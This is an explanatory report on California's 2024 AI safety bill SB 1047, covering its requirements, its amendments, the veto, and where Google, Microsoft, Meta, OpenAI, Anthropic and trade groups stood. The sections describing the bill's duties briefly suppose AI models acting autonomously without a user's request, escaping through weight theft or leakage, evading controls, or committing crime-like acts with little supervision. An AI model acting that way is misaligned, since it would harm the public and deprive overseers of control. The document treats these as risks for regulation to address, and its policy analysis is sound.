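# Google, Microsoft and the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill SB 1047

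## What would SB 1047 have required, and of whom?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required companies that train the largest AI models to take precautions against mass deaths and damage on a comparable scale. It would also have let California's Attorney General sue companies that failed to do so. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, and three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

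Google opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. Microsoft called itself neutral and said it preferred a national law. Both firms were reacting to a bill that kept changing. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten rounds of amendment between 20 March and 22 August, before the Legislature enrolled the bill (prepared the final text for the governor) on 3 September.

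### Which models and which harms

The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) puts nearly all its duties on the developer of a "covered model". A newly trained model is covered if its training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and also costs more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. The developer estimates this cost itself, and the estimate must be reasonable.

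A company could also have become a developer by fine-tuning, which means training an existing covered model further on new data, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. At first, the operation count would usually have decided who qualified. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, well above the dollar minimum. That minimum would have mattered more in later years if computing became cheaper. From 2027 a state department, the Government Operations Agency, could have reset the operation counts every year, but the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation. The agency therefore could not have extended the law to a new model that cost $20 million to train.

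Few models, if any, met the definition when lawmakers debated it. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, that the bill dealt with "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". SB 1047 was aimed at the next generation of models, which a handful of rich companies were preparing to build.

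The harms in question are "critical harms", of which the enrolled text has four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties, or damage of $500 million or more, when a model under little human supervision does something that would be a crime, of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if a person did it;
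- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The text puts no number on "mass casualties". It does limit the link between model and harm: the model must have caused the harm or "materially enabled" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere does not count. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, gave an example of what would still count, a model that pieces together obscure virology papers so that someone can build and release a bioweapon. (Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, so he was explaining a bill that his own organisation sponsored.)

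### What a developer had to do

Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, including by well-funded hackers who break into a network and stay there. The developer would also have had to be able to shut the model down promptly, and to write a "safety and security protocol" setting out its protections, its procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Senior staff would have been responsible for it, and the company would have had to review it every year and publish a copy with trade secrets and security-sensitive passages redacted. The Attorney General could have asked for the full version.

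The shutdown duty covered the training run, the model and any modified versions only if they were under the developer's control, so it was narrower than its reputation. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, which mattered in the dispute over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can run.

Before releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, put safeguards in place, and take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions to that model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally beyond those exempt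 purposes. A company that wanted its engineers to use a new model to write code, for example, would have had to finish the assessment first.

Within 30 days after that first use or release, and again every year, the company would have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to estimate the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause and, unusually, the risk that the company's own protocol would fail to prevent them.

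From 1 January 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted documents, and publish a redacted report. Developers would have had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. Incidents included theft or escape of a model's weights (its trained parameters), a critical failure of the controls around a model, unauthorised use to cause critical harm, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. These events would have counted only if they demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

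The whistleblower rules reached further than the rest of the bill. They would have barred developers of covered models from stopping or punishing employees who went to the Attorney General or the state Labor Commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules. They would also have protected employees who believed that any AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was below the thresholds and the company had broken no law. "Employee" included contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Companies would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

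In June, committee staff called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and wrote that the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, likewise presented the bill as turning the large companies' voluntary commitments into law. Both had reason to make the bill sound mild, especially Wiener. Even if they were right about testing, the bill would also have required an annual outside audit and a signed statement to the state attorney general, whereas a company can revise a voluntary promise when it likes. Wiener made this argument himself after the veto, saying in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

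### Checks on the customers of large computing clusters

A separate part of the bill applied to owners of computing clusters, which it defined as sets of networked machines able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second and suitable for training AI. Running continuously at that rate, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days.

Whenever a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment method, contact details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. The operator would have had to repeat the check each time the customer used that much computing again. It would also have had to keep the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, hold its records for seven years, and be able to promptly shut down the resources the customer used to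 train or run models. The June analysis used the phrase "know your customer", the name for similar rules that banks follow.

The operator would not have had to judge whether the customer's model was safe, or turn anyone away. But the bill set no period over which to count a customer's use, so a large business that only ran a popular model for months, without training one, might also have triggered the checks.

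### Google and Microsoft under these definitions

The bill names no company, and its definition of a developer does not depend on location, so having its headquarters in Washington state would not have exempted Microsoft.

Google fits both of the bill's main roles, developer and cluster operator. Once a Gemini model passed both thresholds, Google would have taken on all the developer duties, from the protocol to the yearly audit. It also rents out computing through Google Cloud, so it would have had to check customers as a cluster operator. The customer rules would probably have added nothing for Gemini, since a company training on its own machines is not a customer in any ordinary sense.

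Microsoft's case takes more untangling, because it stood in several relations to AI models at once.

Microsoft would have had duties as a developer only if it trained a model above the bill's thresholds itself, or spent enough on fine-tuning someone else's. The bill treats an unmodified copy of a covered model, or a copy combined with other software, as a "derivative" of the original and leaves responsibility for it with the company that trained the original. OpenAI would therefore have remained responsible for a GPT model inside a Microsoft product.

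Microsoft would have had more to do as a cloud operator. OpenAI trained its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Asking OpenAI whether it intended to train a covered model would have been a formality. The shutdown requirement was more substantial, because Microsoft would have needed the ability to promptly cut off the computing its most important AI partner used to train and run its models.

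Microsoft also owns GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The bill placed duties on whoever trained a model, not on sites that merely hosted other people's models or software. It might still have affected GitHub's users if it had led developers to publish fewer open models, but that would not have changed GitHub's legal position.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI created no duty either. The closest provision would have let a court hold "affiliated entities" jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to purposely and unreasonably avoid liability, and if that structure would frustrate recovery under the law. An investor that had not done this would seem safe, though the bill did not define "affiliated", which a cautious company lawyer would have noticed.

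Based on the bill's text alone, Google faced heavier obligations than Microsoft in 2024, and Microsoft's depended on how large its own models became. Both companies would have been exempt from the developer rules where those strictly conflicted with the terms of a federal contract.

### How the text changed, from February to the veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and its early text was broader than the one that passed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the 20 March version for a hearing on 2 April, gives a definition of covered model with no cost threshold. A model qualified if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, or if it could be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks as models trained with that much computation. Under the second test, a cheap model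 could have been covered because training methods had improved.

The March version also worked differently. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out that the model had, or might come close to having, a "hazardous capability" of enabling the listed harms. The developer had to certify the determination to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury. This was difficult because the developer had to judge what the model would be able to do before it existed. Only developers who could not make the determination had to adopt the safety protocol and the other precautions.

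The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May. By the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June, the bill included the $100 million threshold. The committee proposed deleting what remained of the early exemption, by then called the "limited duty exemption", which would have made every covered model subject to the full duties. The June version kept the Frontier Model Division, set "reasonable assurance" against critical harm as the standard, and required outside audits from 2028. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) records an 8–0 vote in the privacy committee and a 9–1 vote in the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July.

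Wiener announced the largest set of changes on 15 August, after talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. They appeared in the printed bill on 19 August, with further amendments on 22 August. Calvin's overview itemises them, and the enrolled text bears him out on what went:

- the Frontier Model Division, whose three main tasks (updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors) passed to the Government Operations Agency, under a Board of Frontier Models enlarged from five members to nine;
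- the penalty of perjury, with "certifications" of compliance becoming "statements";
- civil penalties for violations that caused neither harm nor an imminent threat to public safety;
- the explicit mention of shutting down or deleting a model among the orders a court could make;
- the duty to specify particular tests before training, in place of which developers had to record their tests before release;
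- a rule that developers and cloud operators publish uniform prices;
- the requirement that contractors run whistleblower schemes of their own.

The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Other changes were less favorable to the companies. Developers had to publish their redacted protocols and audit reports, instead of sending them only to the Frontier Model Division. Auditors became subject to binding regulations and to penalties for knowing misstatements. The enrolled text also required yearly audits starting in 2026, rather than 2028 as in the June version.

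The Assembly passed this version on 28 August by a recorded vote of 48–16, though Wiener's office announced 49–15 that day. The Senate had to vote again because the Assembly had changed the bill, and it agreed 30–9 on 29 August. Opposition in the Senate had grown from a single no vote in May, even though the text had become easier on developers in most respects. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, objecting mainly that it sorted models by size and cost rather than by how people used them.

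## What positions did Google, Microsoft and the other large firms take?

Until June 2024 the large AI companies left most of the public argument over SB 1047 to their trade associations. Korte and Gardiner (2024) reported in *Big Tech and the little guy*, in Politico's California newsletter of 26 June, that Google and Meta had followed the bill closely for months before they spoke up. By then the bill was already in the Assembly.

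The list of supporters and opponents attached to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis fits this account. It includes nineteen organisations as outright opponents, among them insurance administrators, land title companies and the Flasher Barricade Association. Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

Such lists sort organisations by formal position: support, support if amended, oppose, or oppose unless amended. An organisation that takes either conditional position signals to lawmakers that it is willing to bargain, at least officially.

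### Google

In June, Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, sent Assembly members and the Newsom administration a letter objecting to the bill. She argued, in Korte and Gardiner's summary, that it would inadvertently undercut innovation without doing much about known risks and harms. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, published the week of the August amendments, quotes a harsher claim from Google, that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The quotation may well come from Friend's letter, but the article gives no author or date for it.

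The Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis listed Google's formal position as "oppose unless amended", according to *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

Friend's letter is publicly known only through press summaries and quotations, none of which lists the amendments Google wanted, so outsiders cannot check point by point whether the August amendments met Google's requests. The amendments evidently did not win Google's support. After the veto, Google spokesperson Jenn Crider told The Verge that the company joined "many small and larger developers" in thanking Newsom.

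The evidence does not establish that Google would have rejected every version of the bill. The amendments eased the bill in most respects but added to what companies had to publish, so a company with sincere objections could still have disliked the result. However, "oppose unless amended" committed Google to little, because Google alone would decide whether the amendments were good enough.

### Microsoft

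Microsoft's position is harder to establish because the press quoted Google and Meta directly but hardly quoted Microsoft. The clearest statement comes from an unnamed lobbyist for the company, who told the journalist Garrison Lovely that Microsoft was officially neutral but preferred a national law (*California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, The Nation, 15 August 2024).

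The Markup reports that Microsoft, like Google and Meta, sent lawmakers a "lengthy" letter. The article groups Microsoft with the bill's vocal opponents but doesn't quote the letter, and the only detail it gives about the contents is that Microsoft wrote little about the whistleblower protections. Some accounts cite the Wall Street Journal as reporting that Microsoft proposed substantial amendments.

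These reports are compatible. A company that calls itself neutral registers neither support nor opposition, but its lobbyists can still send lawmakers comments and ask for changes. Microsoft could have written at length, sought large amendments and hoped for a federal law while remaining formally neutral. Transformer's summary of the Judiciary Committee's analysis is consistent with this, since it gives positions for Google, Meta and IBM but none for Microsoft.

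The most likely explanation is that Microsoft bargained in private and took no side in public. Seeing the letter might change that judgement. If Microsoft asked lawmakers to remove the bill's central duties, for instance, "neutral" would understate its opposition.

Lovely published the lobbyist's remark on the day Wiener announced his largest set of amendments, so it must refer to the earlier text. Microsoft does not seem to have taken a public position on the amended bill or the veto.

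Microsoft did not publicly campaign against SB 1047 as Google and Meta did, or call for it to fail. It was not necessarily indifferent, since a company that wants one national law has some reason to be relieved when a state law fails.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who supported the bill, told CalMatters that he had witnessed a safety violation involving Microsoft in 2022. He said the company gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. His allegation makes Microsoft's near-silence on whistleblowers somewhat notable, although Google and Meta also said little about them.

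### Meta, IBM and OpenAI

Rob Sherman, a vice president and deputy chief privacy officer, wrote Meta's letter of 25 June. Korte and Gardiner report that he sent it to Newsom's staff and key lawmakers, while The Markup reports that he sent it to Wiener. Presumably he sent the same letter to all of them.

Meta's Sherman wrote that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI. He objected that it would make developers liable for situations they could not prevent, and that companies would respond by releasing fewer open models. Yet Transformer reported that the Judiciary Committee's analysis listed Meta only as having "concerns". Google was closer to the reverse, with a stronger formal position but milder language. A company's formal position is therefore a poor measure of how hard it was fighting.

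Meta's position changed little in August. Kevin McKinley, who led its public policy work in California, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the company shared the bill's goals but thought its text would be hard to fix by editing. Meta declined to discuss the new amendments.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, went much further than the company's letter. In June he asked whether the bill would end California's technology industry, and he predicted that AI start-ups "will just die" without open-source AI. The letter is better evidence of what Meta told lawmakers.

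IBM registered outright opposition, according to Transformer. That put it in a more hostile formal category than either Google or Meta.

OpenAI waited the longest to take a public position. In mid-August, as Lovely recounts, a spokeswoman opposed the bill in a New York Times article. In the week after the amendments, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill, arguing mainly that the federal government should regulate AI. The letter drew on objections from members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi.

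Kwon sent his letter after Wiener had announced that he was dropping the Frontier Model Division and the perjury provision, so OpenAI's opposition cannot have depended on either. A state legislator can offer little to a company whose main objection is to a state making the law at all.

### Anthropic and Elon Musk

Anthropic's demands are public in full, so readers can compare them with what it got. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that its formal position was "support if amended". Hank Dempsey, its state and local policy lead, signed the letter and wrote bluntly that Anthropic did not support the text as it stood.

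His central proposal was to replace most pre-harm enforcement with liability after a catastrophe. He also asked lawmakers to:

- abolish the Frontier Model Division;
- delete the rules on uniform pricing and on checking cloud customers;
- remove references to perjury;
- limit whistleblower protection to false statements about a company's safety plan, or failures to follow it, and leave contractors out;
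- allow 15 days, instead of 72 hours, to report a safety incident;
- treat a fine-tuned model as new only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

Anthropic got about half of what it asked for. The August amendments met its requests on the Frontier Model Division, pricing and perjury, and narrowed the penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. They adopted its $10 million figure for fine-tuning but not the 10% alternative. The bill kept the checks on cloud customers, the 72-hour deadline and the broad whistleblower protection, which included contractors. Anthropic wanted a state agency to be able to raise the computing thresholds, which would exempt more models, but the enrolled text allowed the agency to move them in either direction.

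Dempsey had written that Anthropic would support the bill if lawmakers made every change, and "may or may not" if they made only some. Its eventual position was between the two. In the week after the amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom setting out the bill's pros and cons. He called it "substantially improved", to the point where its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* described this as "cautious support", which is slightly stronger than Amodei's own words, and other writers have sometimes gone further and called it an endorsement.

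Some supporters of the bill were annoyed that Anthropic bargained over it at all. An unnamed researcher at a top AI company told Lovely that safety colleagues were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter" and seemed to support the bill broadly. Google had invested in Anthropic, but the two companies ended on different sides.

Elon Musk, who owned xAI, a competitor of all these companies, came out for the bill on 26 August, two days before the Assembly vote. He said it was "a tough call" but that California "should probably pass" the bill. He was speaking for himself, and xAI does not appear to have taken a formal position. Axios cautioned that his motives might be mixed, since he had earlier called for a six-month pause in AI development while continuing his own AI projects. Still, if xAI had trained a model above the thresholds, the bill would have applied to it too.

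### What a trade association's letter proves about its members

The trade associations objected to the bill earlier than the companies did and conceded less. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March that the bill would "limit competition and slow innovation". A broader business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce sent its first letter, *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter in Opposition to CA SB 1047* (2024), on 26 March. The coalition's 8 May letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, available from the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), opens in almost the same words.

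The August amendments did not change the coalition's position. On 23 August, in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), the coalition told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. The next month the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto and repeated that there had been "no fixing this bill". Google's formal position, by contrast, was "oppose unless amended", which meant that lawmakers could fix the bill. BSA, a software industry association, had taken the same position in June.

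Most of the large AI companies belonged to at least one of the opposing groups. Lovely lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta as members of TechNet, a technology trade group. The Verge says that Chamber of Progress represented Amazon, Meta and Google. Gizmodo, in a 2025 article about SB 53, names the same three companies as members of both Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, so the evidence for the last membership in the table below dates from a year after the fight over SB 1047.

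| Company | Own position before the August amendments | Own position afterwards | Opposing associations it belonged to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Oppose unless amended | Thanked Newsom for the veto | TechNet, Chamber of Progress, Consumer Technology Association |
| Microsoft | Neutral, preferring a national law | No public statement known | Probably at least one; see below |
| Meta | Listed as having "concerns"; critical letter of 25 June | Declined to discuss the amendments | TechNet, Chamber of Progress, Consumer Technology Association |
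| OpenAI | Against, from mid-August | Against | TechNet |
| Anthropic | Support if amended | Benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | TechNet |
| IBM | Against | No public statement known | Not reported |
| Amazon | No public statement known | No public statement known | TechNet, Chamber of Progress, Consumer Technology Association |
| Apple | No public statement known | No public statement known | TechNet |
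| xAI | No public statement known | Musk personally in favour | Not reported |

Microsoft's entry in the last column is based on a sentence in the newsletter Transformer, which reported that all the major AI companies, including Microsoft, either were lobbying against the bill directly or belonged to organisations that were. It gave TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress as examples of such organisations. If Microsoft was neutral, the sentence implies that it belonged to an opposing group, but does not identify the group.

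There is a reasonable case for holding a company partly responsible for a letter that its association sent, since a company that disliked the campaign could have said so. In Korte and Gardiner's account, Google and Meta let their associations do most of the talking for months, and so benefited from a campaign that did not carry their names. The California Chamber of Commerce also drew on the AI companies' credibility. It told the Assembly that many of its members had signed the White House's voluntary safety commitments, which were promises made by AI developers.

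A trade association's letter can be a bad guide to what any one member thought. Anthropic belonged to TechNet, which opposed the bill, but judged that the amended version would probably do more good than harm. The June committee analysis quotes another association, Chamber of Progress, objecting that the bill gave the largest existing AI models "special treatment" and would entrench their makers. Those makers included Google and Meta, both members of the association, so Google is unlikely to have opposed SB 1047 for that reason.

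Press coverage sometimes left out the companies' direct involvement. Michigan Public (2024), reporting the veto, named "trade groups representing Google and Meta" among the bill's opponents but did not mention the two companies' own letters. Readers could have concluded that the companies had acted only through trade groups.

A company's membership in an association that fought the bill shows that it was prepared to remain in the group, but not that it agreed with any particular argument the group made. An argument should therefore count as Google's or Microsoft's only if the company made it in its own name. The associations' letters are good evidence of the case that the industry as a whole put to lawmakers.

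Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, set up a website against the bill, and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator organised a letter from founders opposing it. Both owned stakes in OpenAI but did not speak for it. The AI company employees who later signed a letter supporting the bill did not speak for their employers either.

By this standard, there is enough material to test Google's arguments against the bill. The material on Microsoft consists of a lobbyist's account that the company was neutral and preferred a national law, and a letter that the press described but did not quote.

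## Would the bill have harmed innovation and open-source AI?

Opponents of SB 1047 said its rules were costly and unclear and would drive AI development out of California. They also predicted that companies such as Meta would stop publishing open-weight models, leaving start-ups and universities with weaker tools. Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither prediction was tested. But much of the reasoning depended on what the bill required, which readers can check against its text.

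### Would AI companies have left California?

The sharpest version of this argument was Google's line that California would become one of the "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The published extracts from its letter don't give the steps that led there. Google's allies did give theirs, and their argument had four premises:

1. Compliance would be expensive, and the duties were so vague that no company could be sure of having met them.
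2. The burden would fall on start-ups as well as on the largest companies.
3. A company could escape the burden by moving to another state or by keeping its models out of California.
4. Enough companies would do so to damage the state's AI industry.

The complaint that the bill was vague had some basis. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, told an audience at Y Combinator in July that he would have trouble knowing how to comply, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. The July text required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained to Wiener on 2 August that the text's only explanation of this phrase was that it did not mean full or practical certainty.

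The August amendments replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have long applied in negligence cases. The enrolled text also listed what a court should consider: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how thoroughly the developer had investigated the risks. Because no single factor would have settled a case, a company would have known what a judge would consider but not how much it had to do to meet the standard.

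Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposed the bill, expected this uncertainty to hold back safety work. In a comment published with *Open Letter*, a September petition asking Newsom for a veto, he predicted that companies would protect themselves by copying one another, and that new safety methods would suffer. The comparison with other companies' protocols gives his prediction some support, but a company with a better protocol than its rivals could have used the same comparison in its defence.

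The bill's cost is harder to judge. Opponents said it would impose costs, but neither Andreessen Horowitz's letter nor the California Chamber of Commerce's August alert gave a figure. A yearly audit and extra record-keeping would probably have added little for a company spending over $100 million on computing for one model. Delays while the company assessed a new model might have cost more.

In his letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) replied that the large companies had already promised to do the safety testing. His reply leaves out the audits and the delay.

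#### Did the $100 million threshold protect start-ups?

Wiener's main reply to concerns about start-ups was that the bill would cover only models costing more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz answered that many AI start-ups had raised more than that from investors. But the threshold applied to the market price of the computing used to train a single model, and start-ups also spend the money they raise on staff, offices and failed experiments.

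The firm also wrote that at least three models already exceeded a threshold in the bill: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. But it used the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied only to companies fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained these three models from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26 operations. Wiener wrote in his July letter that no publicly released model had reached it.

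Andreessen Horowitz then cited Moore's Law, the long-run fall in the price of computing, to argue that the bill would soon cover many start-ups. Because the bill set a fixed dollar minimum, cheaper computing would have had the opposite effect. The Understanding AI article explains that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2024, so as prices fell, companies could train more powerful models without reaching the minimum. Its author worried that the bill might be "toothless".

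Andreessen Horowitz had a better point about fine-tuning. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the July text as using computing power alone to decide whether a fine-tuned model still counted as a version of the original. As computing became cheaper, the rules could therefore have covered smaller companies. The $10 million minimum that Wiener added in August dealt with this. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide from the bill's supporters, says that anyone who fine-tunes a model with less than $10 million of computing "has no obligations under the bill", and the definition of a developer in the enrolled bill is consistent with this.

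One objection about smaller organisations held up. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train models. The enrolled text valued computing at market prices, whatever the developer had paid, so a research coalition using donated supercomputer time could have crossed the $100 million threshold without having $100 million or a legal department. Government bodies were probably exempt, because the text defined a developer as a "person" and its list of persons ended with nongovernmental organisations. The problem was real but small, because very few such groups could have assembled that much computing in 2024.

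#### Could a company have escaped by moving or by withholding its models?

Y Combinator had claimed that companies outside California would gain an advantage because the bill would not burden them. In his July letter, Wiener called this false. He wrote that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, in the same way as the state's data privacy law, so moving a headquarters to Texas would not exempt a developer.

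Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill contained no such rule, and the wording supports this. The chapter of the enrolled text that sets out developers' duties never mentions doing business in California. It defines a developer as anyone who trains a covered model, without mentioning location, which on its face is even broader than Wiener's description.

The firm argued that courts presume a state law stops at the state's borders, so a company could escape the bill by leaving California. It also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened commerce between states. These arguments are hard to reconcile, since a law that out-of-state companies could ignore would burden interstate commerce less. A court would probably have had to decide how far the bill reached. California probably could have enforced it against companies selling there, in which case a company would have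 had to give up its Californian customers as well as its Californian offices to escape it. Google, with its headquarters in Mountain View, was unlikely to do either.

Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, raised a more plausible risk in a letter to Wiener on 7 August, warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California". She cited Meta's recent decision not to release its advanced multimodal models (models that handle images and other media as well as text) in Europe because of what she called the "precautionary rules" there.

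The example shows that a large company will give up a rich market, at least for a while. Andreessen Horowitz added Apple, though the article it cited concerned Europe's law on large technology platforms, not a law on AI safety. Neither company was based in Europe, so each could withhold a product there and carry on as before at home. SB 1047's duties, by contrast, began before training and applied to internal use, so a company that trained its models in California would have had to write the protocol, assess the model and hire the auditor even if it never offered the model to Californians. Withholding products made more sense for a developer in another state or country with no other business in California.

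OpenAI quoted Lofgren's warning in a letter two weeks later. According to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, members of Congress led by Lofgren also repeated it to Newsom, again using Meta as the example. The warning's several signatories therefore relied on only one or two cases.

#### How many companies would have gone?

Wiener told a Y Combinator audience that technology companies had said "everyone was going to leave" over California's 2018 privacy law, but they stayed. He also recalled predictions that Miami and Austin would replace San Francisco. The privacy law is a reasonable precedent if SB 1047 reached companies outside the state in the same way, but the lack of an exodus after one law is only limited evidence about the effects of another.

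Andreessen Horowitz's evidence was weaker than it looked. The firm noted that California ranked ninth among states for new technology businesses in 2023, that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023, and that Apple, HP and Tesla had moved headquarters or built large sites elsewhere. All of this happened before the bill existed. These facts may show that California was an expensive place to do business, but the firm did not separate the effect of regulation from that of rents, taxes or the general fall in technology hiring.

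At least one start-up, Nous Research, reported that it was leaving. Its founder, Jeffrey Quesnelle, wrote beside his signature on the September petition that the company had begun moving its corporate offices out of California because of SB 1047. Nous was known for modifying other companies' open-weight models, so it would have had no developer duties under the final text unless it spent more than $10 million on a single round of fine-tuning. If Meta had decided not to publish a Llama model, moving to another state would not have given Nous access to it. Quesnelle's decision is evidence that the bill frightened people, which can itself do economic harm, but not that compliance was unaffordable. SB 53, the narrower law that California passed a year later, is a better test of whether AI companies leave.

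Google's claim was exaggerated but partly true. Few governments had any binding rules on the most advanced models in 2024, so almost any such law would have put California among the strictest. But the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force that August, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the figure in SB 1047, and the Act also regulates many everyday uses of AI.

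Wiener overstated his case too. He told reporters in late August that the bill was "not going to in any way impede innovation" (Fortune, 2024), but a rule that can stop a company from releasing a model is bound to impede some innovation. The more defensible claim is that the bill would have slowed a few very rich companies somewhat, wherever they were based.

### Would companies have stopped publishing open-weight models?

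The open-source argument is stronger than the argument about companies leaving, and part of it still applied after every amendment. Start-ups and academics rely on models that richer companies publish. Opponents said SB 1047 would hold those companies responsible for modified copies and require them to be able to shut copies down. Since no company can control a model once strangers have downloaded it, they argued, a cautious company would stop publishing.

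Hardly anyone disputed that open-source AI was valuable, but people disagreed about how the bill would affect it. LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that people had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than 300 million times. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told the July event at Y Combinator that open-weight models helped smaller companies bring their ideas to market. Wiener said he strongly supported open source.

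#### The shutdown duty

Lofgren wrote that "kill switches" would "decimate the ecosystems that spring up around AI models", because no entrepreneur would build on a system that its developer could turn off at any time. The AI Alliance, an industry group launched by IBM and Meta, had earlier objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the kill-switch requirement would dramatically affect open-source developers.

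Wiener had already amended the bill by the time Lofgren wrote. He told her on 11 August, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that a developer had to be able to shut down only the models in its possession. Andreessen Horowitz had read the July wording as applying that limit to modified copies but not to the original model, so a developer might still have been responsible for an unmodified copy on someone else's computer. Whichever reading was right, the enrolled version applied the words "controlled by a developer" to both the original model and modified copies, so the claim that Meta would need a switch for every downloaded copy of Llama was wrong from then on.

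The separate shutdown rule for cloud companies remained. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected to it on 23 August, warning that customers might leave American cloud providers. The rule could have affected a start-up running an open model on a very large rented cluster, but it would have changed little, because a company that rents computers already depends on the owner to keep them running.

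Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, went further in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024) and argued that the bill would help open models. He compared the shutdown capability to the circuit breakers in an electrical grid, which do not discourage anyone from making electrical products. He reasoned that businesses that build on a dangerous model can themselves be sued, so they would find a model more attractive if it could be stopped once it began to cause catastrophic harm.

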